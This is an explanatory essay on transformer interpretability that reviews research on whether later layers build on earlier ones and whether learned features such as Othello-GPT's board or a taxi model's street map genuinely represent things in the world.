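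Researchers at York University in Canada tested whether brain activity predicts an image network's features, the reverse of the usual test. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* reports that brain activity predicts many of the features poorly, whereas recordings from one brain predict those from another about equally well in both directions. The features that brain activity did predict were also better at predicting human behaviour. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, found a compatible result in 162 networks. Some dimensions of their activations recurred across many networks, while others appeared in only a few. The recurring dimensions were easier to interpret and more related to what an object is. Networks with more of them better predicted both monkey brain activity and people's judgements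 of similarity. Neither the networks' design nor their training data, size or accuracy explained which dimensions recurred.

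## Do later layers of a language model build on earlier ones?

A later layer of a transformer could use little of what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream and still improve the prediction. Whether this happens is hard to test on ordinary text, because nobody has a complete list of the rules that produced it. Physicists at EPFL in Lausanne therefore invented artificial languages with known rules and measured what a network gains by computing its answer level by level.

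### A language with hidden symbols

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, call their invention the random hierarchy model. It generates strings of letters that fall into classes, and the network has to name the class of each string. A toy version might have two classes, three hidden symbols (A, B and C), three letters (x, y and z) and these rules:

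- class 1 → AB or AC
- class 2 → BA or CC
- A → xy or zx
- B → yy or xz
- C → zz or yx

To make a string of class 1, the generator might choose AB, turn A into xy and B into xz, and output xyxz. The training data includes the letters and the class but not the hidden symbols, such as A and B. A can also become zx, so swapping xy for zx where it came from A never changes the class. Cagnetta and colleagues call such interchangeable groups of letters synonyms.

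A network that had learned the synonyms could simplify its problem by replacing xyxz with AB, for example. It would then only have to learn which pairs of hidden symbols belong to which class. The examples don't include the hidden symbols, but the frequencies of the letter pairs in each class reveal the synonyms. In the second half of the string, xy and zx occur only in class 2, yy and xz occur only in class 1, and zz and yx occur equally often in both, which is enough to sort the six pairs into A, B and C.

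The full model has n_c classes, L levels of rules, m ways of rewriting each symbol and s symbols in each rewriting, and it picks the rules at random. The number of possible strings is

N = n_c · m^((s^L − 1)/(s − 1))

but the number of training examples that deep networks needed was only about

P* ≈ n_c · m^L

In one case that the researchers tested, with n_c = m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, there are 16,777,216 possible strings and P* is 4,096. With a fourth level, the number of strings would rise to about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ and P* to only 32,768. (A network counted as having learned the task once its error on new strings fell below a tenth of the error from guessing.)

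Networks with just two layers did far worse and needed a large share of all possible strings. Deep networks also did badly when Cagnetta and colleagues trained them in a way that leaves their internal features almost unchanged, even if their design fitted the grammar. Depth helps, then, because it lets a network learn features for the intermediate levels. To check that the successful networks had done so, the researchers measured how much each layer reacts when synonyms change places:

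S = average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x′)‖² ÷ average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²

Here f_k(x) stands for the activations of layer k on the string x, x′ is the same string with synonyms swapped at one level of the grammar, and y is an unrelated string. A value near zero means the layer represents synonyms almost identically. In trained networks, layers from the second on were insensitive to swaps between synonymous groups of letters. Layers from the third on were also insensitive to swaps one level higher, and so on up the grammar. This insensitivity appeared at the training-set size at which the networks learned the task.

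The formula for P* can be explained by comparing real differences between classes with chance variation. A group of letters is slightly more common in some classes than in others, and the typical size of this difference, relative to the average, is about (m^L/mv)^(−1/2), where v is the number of symbols at each level. In a training set of P strings, chance alone makes the observed frequencies vary by about (P/(n_c·mv))^(−1/2). The two quantities are equal at P = n_c·m^L, where the real differences begin to stand out. Cagnetta and colleagues proved that training a simplified network makes use of the differences at this training-set size, but for full deep networks the formula is empirical. They also built a version of the task in which no group of letters is more common in any class, and even deep networks trained on more than 90% of all strings did little better than guessing.

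In this task, the network finds the hidden structure by exploiting statistics, and it fails when the telltale statistics are missing. We therefore can't contrast exploiting statistics with grasping structure here, as people who doubt that networks understand often do. A sceptic can fairly reply that the task suits a layered network unusually well, because all its strings have the same length and branching shape, and every group of letters has only one possible parent.

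### Sentences of many shapes

Real sentences vary in shape, and a run of words can often belong to more than one structure. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) adds both complications to the random hierarchy model by letting each symbol expand into two or three symbols. With three levels of rules, sentences are 8 to 27 tokens long and can have 1,872 tree shapes. The shape in which every symbol expands into three allows on the order of 10¹⁶ sentences by itself, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sentences.

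Parley trained small transformers, similar in design to OpenAI's GPT-2, to predict the last token of a sentence from the rest. He then tested them on sentences built only from groups of three, which made up about one in 8,000 of the training sentences. The prediction error fell in steps separated by long plateaus, and the height of each plateau could be calculated from the grammar. At first the networks used only the last few tokens and could not distinguish a final group of three from a final pair that happened to follow another token. They improved when they began to represent the hidden symbol behind the previous group of three, because two complete groups of three in a row are very unlikely to be a coincidence. On later plateaus they used two levels of rules and then all three. At each stage, a probe could read the hidden symbol that the next improvement required.

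When every sentence had the same shape, a three-layer network handled one level of grammar per layer, as the simple picture of stacked layers suggests. But when sentence shapes varied, the most abstract hidden symbol became readable around the middle of the network, in both six-layer and twelve-layer transformers. Later layers gradually improved the prediction of the last token.

Parley compares this arrangement to the inside–outside algorithm, a standard method for analysing ambiguous sentences. The algorithm first works up from the words, listing the hidden symbols that could have produced each stretch of the sentence. It then works back down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out candidates that do not fit. For example, two neighbouring tokens may look like a valid pair, but pairing them may make it impossible to complete the sentence with the remaining tokens.

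Abstraction probably peaks in the middle layers because a language model starts with tokens and has to end with a particular token. An image classifier can put its most abstract features last because its output is a category. A language model may have to work out the structure of a whole sentence to output a word like "the". The final layer is therefore likely to be the wrong place to look for a language model's most advanced understanding of a text.

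Parley used probes rather than interventions and studied only one grammar. The three-layer networks never reached the best possible score on sentences of varying shape, but he does not claim to have proved that they couldn't. Training was better and more stable with six layers than with fewer, and twelve layers brought almost no further gain.

### The middle layers of real models

The best-known early evidence about real language came from Ian Tenney and colleagues in 2019. They trained probes on the layers of BERT, a Google transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Information about parts of speech became available first, then grammatical structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions referred to the same thing. Engineers used to chain together separate programs to analyse text in a similar order. BERT followed this order only on average.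 On some sentences, an early classification changed as later layers brought in more context, such as "Toronto" changing from a place to a sports team.

Models that predict the next token show a rise and fall similar to the one in Parley's transformers. Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) distinguish four stages, in which a model joins word pieces into words, builds features, combines them into predictions and then sharpens the result. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) describes related work by Oscar Skean and colleagues, who compared layers across model designs, sizes and tasks. They found that activations from intermediate layers consistently worked better for other tasks than those from the final layers, especially in models that predict the next token.

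Brain recordings offer another way to compare layers. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) used brain scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories, and electrode recordings from nine people who heard a half-hour podcast. In all six language models, the last layer was the best at predicting the next token, but the layer that best predicted brain activity was 40% to 70% of the way through the model.

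Cheng and colleagues explain how well a layer predicts brain activity by its intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways its activations vary from one text to another. In the brain scans, a layer whose intrinsic dimension was one standard deviation higher predicted brain activity 0.63 standard deviations better. After they accounted for intrinsic dimension, how well a layer predicted the next token explained almost nothing more. They conclude that language models resemble the brain mainly because both abstract meaning from words, rather than because both predict the next word.

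The recordings support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Activations that vary in more ways can help a statistical model fit the recordings, whether or not the variation has to do with meaning. López-Cardona and colleagues mention a similar problem in comparisons between models, where Lin and colleagues found that the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed after they controlled for the length of the activation vectors. But Cheng and colleagues have one result that goes beyond correlation. When they trained models further to predict brain activity, both the intrinsic dimension and the amount of semantic information in the activations rose.

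### Levels of concepts inside one layer

A network's layers form a hierarchy based on the order of computation, which is different from a hierarchy of concepts, where broader categories include narrower ones. A single layer can encode "dog", "mammal" and "animal" as directions in its space of activations. So even if middle layers are more abstract than early ones, these concepts don't have to appear in three successive layers.

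Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for chains such as Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia in the intermediate layers of four models. Given the words "Osaka is part of", they estimated a linear map from the activations for "Osaka" to those for "Japan" in a later layer:

R(s) = Ws + b

where s is the vector for the smaller category, and W and b differ for each level of the hierarchy and each subject area. Running such a map backwards gives a direction for being part of Japan, and the map for a higher level gives one for being part of Asia. To see whether the maps worked beyond their training examples, the researchers estimated them on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

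In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the directions identified the right parent category for 52% of research topics, 68% of places and 93% of organisations. Sakata and colleagues then changed the model's activations, for example by subtracting the direction for France from the activations for "Paris" and adding the one for Germany. After these interventions, the model rated the new parent as more probable than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the subject area. Qwen3 14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was much harder to steer. On examples that all four models could answer, interventions on animals and other organisms succeeded in only 12% of cases.

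Some of the maps' mistakes show that each level has its own direction, which a researcher can read without first reading the level below. The maps placed Leping, a city in China, in India but correctly placed it in Eastern Asia. They also classified the dolphin correctly as a cetacean but wrongly as a fish. Sakata and colleagues had already removed the questions that a model got wrong, so these errors probably lie in the maps and don't show that the model classifies dolphins as fish.

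Kiho Park and colleagues, whose work Sakata and colleagues build on, found a hierarchy of concepts in the fixed table that a model uses at the very end to turn its final vector into a score for each token. The table encodes different levels of the hierarchy in directions almost at right angles to each other. A table performs no sequence of steps, so a model can represent that dogs are mammals without its layers computing one category from the other. Conversely, adding a long column of numbers takes many successive steps but involves no categories of this kind. Evidence that a model has organised its concepts well is therefore not evidence that its later layers build on its earlier ones.

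### What the second half of the layers does

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) first find that among 132 models on a public leaderboard, those with more layers scored better, even after correcting for layer width. They then ask whether the extra layers carry out more complex computations or the same ones in smaller steps. They mainly study Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers if an attention layer and the MLP layer after it count as one, as is usual.

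Because each layer adds to the residual stream, its contribution is easy to isolate. If h_l is the stream that enters layer l, and a_l and m_l are the outputs of its attention and MLP parts, the relative size of the contribution is

‖a_l + m_l‖ / ‖h_l‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. On ten school-level maths problems, this ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Part of the explanation is rather dull, since the stream grows longer as layers add to it and an addition of the same length then changes it less. But the direction of the additions also changed at the midpoint. Before it, many layers tended to write against what was already in the stream, which suggests that they were erasing features. After it, layers mostly strengthened what was there.

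In a second experiment, the researchers skipped one layer by passing its input straight to the next and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half affected many of the layers above it. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers above, but it changed the model's prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. Each late layer therefore seems to make its own adjustment to the prediction without relying much on the adjustments before it.

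The contrast was starker when the researchers skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens in a text and looked at the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half then made almost no difference, except for a few layers at the very top. If the late layers were computing partial results, such as the subtotal of a sum, later tokens should have used them. Results from the logit lens, a method that treats the stream partway through the model as if it were the final output, are consistent with this finding. From around the middle onwards, the five most likely tokens began to match the model's final top five.

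Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder questions use more layers. If a model breaks a problem into steps, each step depends on the result of the one before, so a problem with more steps should use later layers. They replaced a single token's stream at a chosen layer with an uninformative average, to find how far into the model that token still mattered. In an arithmetic problem, every token remained important until about the middle of the model, and tokens from later steps did not remain important any deeper into the model than the rest. The result for a question with two linked facts was less clear, though the second half of the model again seemed to contribute little.

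For a broader test, they calculated a depth score:

d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

where e_l is the importance of layer l for later tokens. In a model with four layers of importance 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score would be 20/10 = 2.0, and if all four were equally important it would be 2.5. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts that a question linked together.

The last comparison used two Qwen 2.5 models, with 28 and 48 layers. Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger one and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's activations. If the extra layers did something new, the maps should have failed to predict their activations. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through the smaller model corresponded to one about halfway through the larger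 one. They take this as a sign that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

These experiments give fairly good evidence that the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly refines its prediction of the next word, but much weaker evidence that the model never combines intermediate results. Many of the measurements use only ten problems, the depth scores use 20 questions at each level, and the linear maps cover a single pair of models. Qwen 3 32B also behaved differently from the other models. Its early layers seemed to gather information separately until around layer 40, where the model began to combine it, and its late layers contributed more than its early ones.

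The argument about difficulty also has a gap, because the first half of Llama 3.1 70B has 40 layers, more than enough for a chain of two or three steps. If a third step pushed the computation only a couple of layers deeper, an average over 20 questions could easily miss it. A model could also use the same sequence of layers for easy and hard questions and combine intermediate results only when a question requires it. The researchers acknowledge that they have not explained how the models solve harder problems without using more depth.

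### From Dallas to Austin

A single example can provide the positive evidence that these averages lack. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which never mentions Texas by name. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute made of sparse features, which are easier to interpret, then tracked which features raised the activation of which others.

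Researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features responding to the request for a capital to promote the answer "Austin". To test whether Texas was an intermediate step, they replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have produced that answer, so in this case a later computation built on an earlier one.

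The same analysis found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. A two-step inference and a direct association both contributed to the answer, a mixture of the kind Beckmann and Queloz expect in language models. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this example is a favourable one.

This circuit is compatible with most of what Csordás and colleagues measured, because two steps can easily fit into the part of a model where layers influence each other. It does count against their stronger claim that no composition takes place. They cite the work and describe such circuits as small operations that combine into a larger one. In their view, nobody has yet shown that a model can use the same mechanism sometimes to produce an answer directly and sometimes to feed a result into another high-level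 mechanism. The Texas features are a plausible candidate, since they might also help the model say which state Dallas is in, but the Dallas experiment alone does not show this.

Other research suggests that models can make such two-step inferences for some subjects but not others. Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024) built questions meant to exclude shortcuts like the one from Dallas to Austin, and selected cases in which a model knew both facts it had to combine. The best models combined the facts correctly about 80% of the time when the unstated middle step was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. This gap is evidence against a general ability to chain facts together, and suggests that training builds the connection only for some kinds of fact.

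### Facts that arrive too late

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Eden Biran and colleagues offer an explanation for some of these failures. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", for example, a model has to identify John Lennon before it can look up his wife. They found that models usually completed the first step in early layers and began the second in later ones. Sometimes the second step seemed to begin too late, after the layers that could have supplied the second fact had already run. The researchers tested this by copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and letting the model continue from there. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly, at least one such copy produced the right answer.

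This result makes sense only if particular layers hold particular facts, and there is independent evidence that they do. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues corrupted the name of a subject in a sentence, such as the Space Needle, and then restored individual activations to see which ones brought back the correct fact. Restoring MLP activations in the model's middle layers had a large effect at the last token of the name. Sakata and colleagues describe other work, which found that a single linear map can approximate fairly well how the intermediate layers get from a musician to his instrument, such as from Miles Davis to the trumpet.

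Recalling a fact is different from assembling parts into a whole. A car detector combines windows and wheels that are already in the photograph, but the name "Miles Davis" contains no part of a trumpet, so the layer has to supply the instrument from its weights. In this respect the layer resembles a lookup table, although the entry is for a person whom the model may recognise under many descriptions, not for a fixed string of letters.

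The order of the layers also limits what such a table can do. A program can consult the same table repeatedly, but a transformer runs through each layer only once in a single pass for one token. If a fact is stored in layer 20 and the model doesn't identify the right person until layer 30, it can't return to layer 20 to look up the fact during that pass. To use the fact both early and late in a chain of reasoning, the model needs a second copy in a later layer. A person who knows whom Lennon married can use that knowledge at any point in an argument, which is part of what people usually mean by understanding a fact rather than merely storing it.

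### Thinking on paper

A model can get around this limit by writing down its intermediate results. If it first writes "Dallas is in Texas", the word "Texas" becomes part of the text and enters the model at the first layer. The model can then use all its layers to look up the capital of Texas.

When a language model processes a fixed text, no chain of computation can be longer than its number of layers. Attention in layer 30 can read the streams of earlier tokens only as they stood when they entered layer 30, so it can't use a result the model reached in layer 60, even for a token much earlier in the text. Writing removes this limit because the model feeds its own output back in as input. If an 80-layer model writes ten tokens before its answer, the answer can depend on a chain of up to 11 × 80 = 880 layers.

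Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions about numerical precision, transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only a limited class of problems if they must answer without writing intermediate tokens. That class leaves out some tasks that seem to require one step after another. If the transformers can write enough intermediate tokens, they can solve any problem that a circuit with a corresponding number of steps can solve. The proof shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't establish whether ordinary training finds them.

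Csordás and colleagues describe written reasoning as a way of moving the missing composition from the residual stream into the text. They think this helps because training can provide examples of the intermediate steps, and because choosing a definite word removes some of the noise from an uncertain internal state. But the model has to pass information on as a series of tokens, which carry far less than its internal vectors could. It also learns which steps to write from texts whose authors leave out steps they find obvious, such as routine arithmetic.

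When a model writes a page of reasoning before answering correctly, the answer is evidence about the model together with its notes. It doesn't settle whether the model grasps the connection between two facts without them. A person can understand multiplication and still need paper to multiply two large numbers. But if they knew that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and couldn't connect these facts without writing them down, they would seem to lack some understanding.

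Some developers have tried to get the benefits of written reasoning without the words by letting a model run its layers repeatedly on its own internal state. Whether this will help depends on why current models make so little use of their later layers. To find the cause, Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic. These models, including those with the standard transformer design, used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, and when models had to predict only the answers and not the questions. Further training on the same kind of arithmetic hardly changed how a pretrained Llama model used its layers. Transformers can therefore learn to build on their earlier layers more than Llama does, and Llama seems to do this less at least partly because it learned to predict ordinary text.

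## Do learned features stand for things in the world?

Researchers who find a direction in a network's activations usually name it after whatever activates it, such as Texas, a mammal or the left eye of a dog. The name suggests that the direction represents the thing, when it may only vary with it. Beckmann and Queloz point out that such correlations should be common. A network that learns to predict data from a complicated process has to compress the data into internal variables, and efficient compression makes some of these vary with the data's real causes, whether or not anything in the network uses them to represent those causes.

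The needle of a car's fuel gauge stands for the amount of fuel in the tank. The car's weight also varies with the fuel but doesn't stand for it. Nothing in the car uses the weight to show when to refuel, and the weight can't misrepresent the fuel level as a stuck needle can.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Philosophers debating language models set roughly five conditions for saying that a feature represents something. The feature must respond to that thing in its many forms, and nothing else may activate it as strongly. It must affect what the system does about the thing, and some of the system's success must depend on the feature tracking it. The feature must also be capable of being wrong about the thing.

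The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 does well on range and specificity. It responds to the bridge's name, to pictures of it, and to indirect phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF". It may respond weakly to similar bridges or other sights in San Francisco, but only the Golden Gate Bridge activates it most strongly. Amplifying the feature made the model claim to be the bridge and lead conversations on any topic back to it, which is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour.

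Amplification is weaker evidence of exploitation, since the amplified feature made the model's answers worse. Beckmann and Queloz argue that in normal use the feature helps the model name the orange bridge in San Francisco. That is plausible, but a direct test would suppress the feature and check whether the model fails on questions about this bridge while still answering questions about the Brooklyn Bridge. The later experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California gives better evidence. The model answered "Sacramento", which is correct for the state they put in, so it must have used the feature for the purpose its name suggests.

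Applying the condition about error requires knowing what would make an activation wrong in normal use. Claude's claim to be a bridge was false, but it doesn't settle this, because the researchers caused it by forcing the activation. Mollo and Millière, whom Beckmann and Queloz cite, answer that training is a form of selection. If training preserved a state because it responded to the bridge, then its function is to respond to the bridge, and it malfunctions when it responds to something else. A critic can object that training selected only for predicting tokens, so the state's function may be to mark text about the bridge. This objection raises the separate question of whether text alone can give meaning to a network's states.

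Other features respond to an even wider range of inputs. An eye feature that Tarng and colleagues described in 2025 responds to words for eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley and to lines of code that draw eyes. But for most such features, nobody has a complete list of when they should be active, which is why some of the best evidence about representation comes from board games.

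### A board that the network never saw

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly give the colour of the disc on a square, because a disc may change colour many times during a game.

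The network, Othello-GPT, received each game as a string of tokens such as E3, D3 and C5. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start, and they carried no information about which squares are neighbours. After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training.

To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a new one on data that excluded every game beginning with C5, one of the four possible openings. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the new network's error rate was still only 0.02%. Memorised sequences can't explain that, although some boards from the missing games can also arise from other sequences of moves.

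The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, were wrong at least 20% of the time. A nonlinear probe with two layers was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer. Such a probe might be able to work out some of the board itself from traces of the moves, so Li and colleagues also tried it on a network with random weights. Its error there stayed above 25%, so most of the information must have come from training.

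Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been looking for the wrong thing. The network encodes a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. Then

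colour = m · t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A weighted sum of m and t can't reproduce this product, so a linear probe for colour fails even if both numbers are easy to read. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose to 99.6%, from about 75% for black, white and empty.

The network might not use the board that a probe can read from its activations, so both teams changed that board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, where the network could not have memorised the answers from a game,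 the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the residual stream, v is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at one square, and α sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the intervention.

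Researchers built Othello-GPT only for experiments like these, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They found that it represents the best future moves, and that its output depends on these representations in some positions. Nobody has played those moves yet, so the representations can't simply be traces of the input.

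### Jet streams in a climate model

Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who doubts that the board a probe finds in Othello-GPT is evidence of understanding. The sceptic draws a comparison with a climate model. A classifier with the right background knowledge could find jet streams, which are bands of fast wind high in the atmosphere, in the model's simulation even if the model has no variable for them. Nobody would conclude from this that the climate model understands jet streams.

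They have three replies. One is that the network turned out to encode the board linearly, while a network that only happened to contain the information could have encoded it in a far more complicated way. This reply has some force against a sceptic who expects a complicated encoding. But a jet stream might also be easy to read from a weighted sum of wind speeds, so a simple format doesn't prove that anything uses the information.

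Another reply is that Othello-GPT's internal arrangement of the squares resembles the board. Beckmann and Queloz took the probe directions for all the squares and plotted them along the two dimensions in which they vary most. Neighbouring squares landed near each other, and rows and columns formed rough lines. An ordinary program could store the squares at arbitrary memory addresses, which would show no such pattern. This is the weakest reply, as Beckmann and Queloz partly admit. They did not test whether Othello-GPT uses the layout, and Li and colleagues saw a jumbled version of the grid even in a network with random weights, so the probing method may contribute to the pattern.

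The remaining reply is that editing Othello-GPT's code for the board changes its moves in the predicted way. This reply is much stronger, but it doesn't fully separate Othello-GPT from a climate model, since a modeller could also shift a simulated jet stream and watch the storms move. Training provides a better contrast. It adjusted Othello-GPT's weights to produce legal moves, and the network produces them by using its code for the board. A simulated jet stream is a by-product of equations that people wrote about air, and no part of the climate model has the function of tracking it. This difference is a good reason to say that Othello-GPT represents the board, but it doesn't show that Othello-GPT understands Othello, and the sceptic's example was about understanding.

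### Late in the game

If the network always worked out the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move the correct moves sometimes appear first, and that this becomes more common towards the end of the game. The probes also become less accurate in late positions. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simple rule about the edge of the board or the neighbouring discs may be enough to predict a legal move.

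The network still uses its board representation after move 30. When Nanda and colleagues edited the representation in those positions, the average number of errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112. They suspect that several circuits work side by side, and they couldn't tell whether the network uses the board less because it has simpler methods or uses simpler methods because it can't keep the board accurate. On the account of exploitation above, the network therefore relies on the board representation heavily in some positions and less in others.

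Researchers who later tried to reverse-engineer the network found signs that it computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. They couldn't rule out that a compact algorithm also exists. The finding concerns how the network computes the board, so it is compatible with the network having a real representation of it.

### Taxis in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed that legal moves are poor evidence of a good internal map. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns of 1,000 spaces, where players keep dropping discs until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random would have no information about the board but would look almost perfect on a test of single moves. Its choice can be illegal only if some column is full, and no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or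 about 99.3%, of possible positions.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard. Let q(s) be the state of the world after a sequence of moves s. A model has recovered the world's rules if

L_model(s) = L_world(q(s)) for every s

where L_world is the set of continuations that the world allows from that state, and L_model is the set to which the model gives more than a negligible probability at each step. Two tests follow from this. If two routes end at the same place, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they end at different places, the model should allow the right continuations after one that it rules out after the other. The difference may show only after many moves, so the tests have to look further ahead than the next one.

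Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N NW NE". The models' predicted next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they often found the shortest route. But they did badly on the researchers' new tests of whether they had learned the map. The map reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models' route planning broke down when the researchers forced detours.

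On the same tests, Othello-GPT does well when trained on random games and badly when trained on championship games. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes also did better on the version trained on random games, with a lowest error of 1.7%, compared with 9.4% for the championship version. Good players' games cover only a small part of what the rules allow, so they are a worse guide to the rules.

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of a taxi model that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks. The model made legal turns 99% of the time, and the researchers found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. The features also encode streets. When the researchers activated the feature for one intersection and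 gave the model a legal move, the feature for the correct next intersection increased the most in 76.6% of cases and was among the top five in 93.3%.

The model uses this map. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the encoded position to an intersection beside the destination, the model's next move was one that would reach the destination from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, though that is a generous standard. A separate set of activations encodes the direction of the destination. Removing them left the moves legal but made the model much worse at reaching distant places.

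According to the reanalysis, a model with a good map can still produce impossible streets because of interference. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, with 90% of their variation in only 244 dimensions, so activating one intersection slightly activates others. Training rides typically started nine moves from their destination. In the test behind the reconstructed map, the start and the destination were a median of 32 moves apart, and the rides often wandered. When a ride is long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens and the noise grows. Another intersection can then become the most active one, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the noise from the position code, the probability of an illegal move fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the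 kind of failure.

These slips also illustrate the missing condition, that a representation can be wrong. The model activates the feature for the wrong intersection through its own computation, without the kind of intervention Templeton and colleagues used with the bridge, and this error explains the bad turn.

The model fails on detours in a similar way. In their version of the test, Beckmann and colleagues overrode the model with the least likely legal move three times out of four, and 25.6% of rides included an illegal move. Individually, the forced moves did no special damage, but they kept the taxi far from its destination until the position signal weakened. Beckmann and colleagues also inspected 146 pairs of routes that end at the same intersection. The activations encoded the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test of having the same continuations.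 The failures came from errors later in the continuations. With a 1% chance of an error at each move, about 40% of 50-move continuations would contain at least one.

If the reanalysis is right, Vafa and colleagues were wrong to infer an incoherent map from this model's incoherent routes. Someone with a perfect street map can still take a wrong turn after losing track of where she is. But although the reanalysis explains why the model fails on detours, the model still fails, so someone who cares mainly about what a system can do has no reason to think better of it. The detailed results also concern the model trained on random walks, so they don't show that the models trained on shortest routes have equally good maps.

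### Predicting orbits without gravity

Intersections with the same legal turns also have similar features in the map. When intersections are grouped by their legal turns, 91% have features closer to their own group's average than to the average of any of the other 103 groups. Beckmann and colleagues regard this as useful because when the model confuses two intersections with the same legal turns, its next move is still legal. They note that Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in 2025 that sequence models similarly tend to group together states that allow the same next moves.

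In that 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. According to Newton, the force that produces an orbit is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model further to output this force, to see whether it had learned something from which the force would be easy to obtain. The forces it produced did not follow Newton's law, and the formula that best described them changed with the sample of solar systems.

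A model doesn't need Newton's law to continue an orbit. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses without knowing the law of gravity, and a network can extend a smooth curve with even less knowledge. The orbit study is therefore good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the underlying law. It is weaker evidence about what the network does represent because, as in the taxi case, a network may fail a new task either because it lacks a representation or because it doesn't use one it has.

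Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes states that have a function inside a system from models that represent by resembling their target. Most parts of a fine-grained model correspond to something in the target, which isn't true of a highly idealised one. A lattice gas, for example, treats a fluid as points that move on a grid in discrete steps. It can predict large-scale flow, but anyone who took the grid literally would draw false conclusions about real fluids. Duede argues that there is no general reason to think the inner parts of deep networks correspond to parts of what the networks model.

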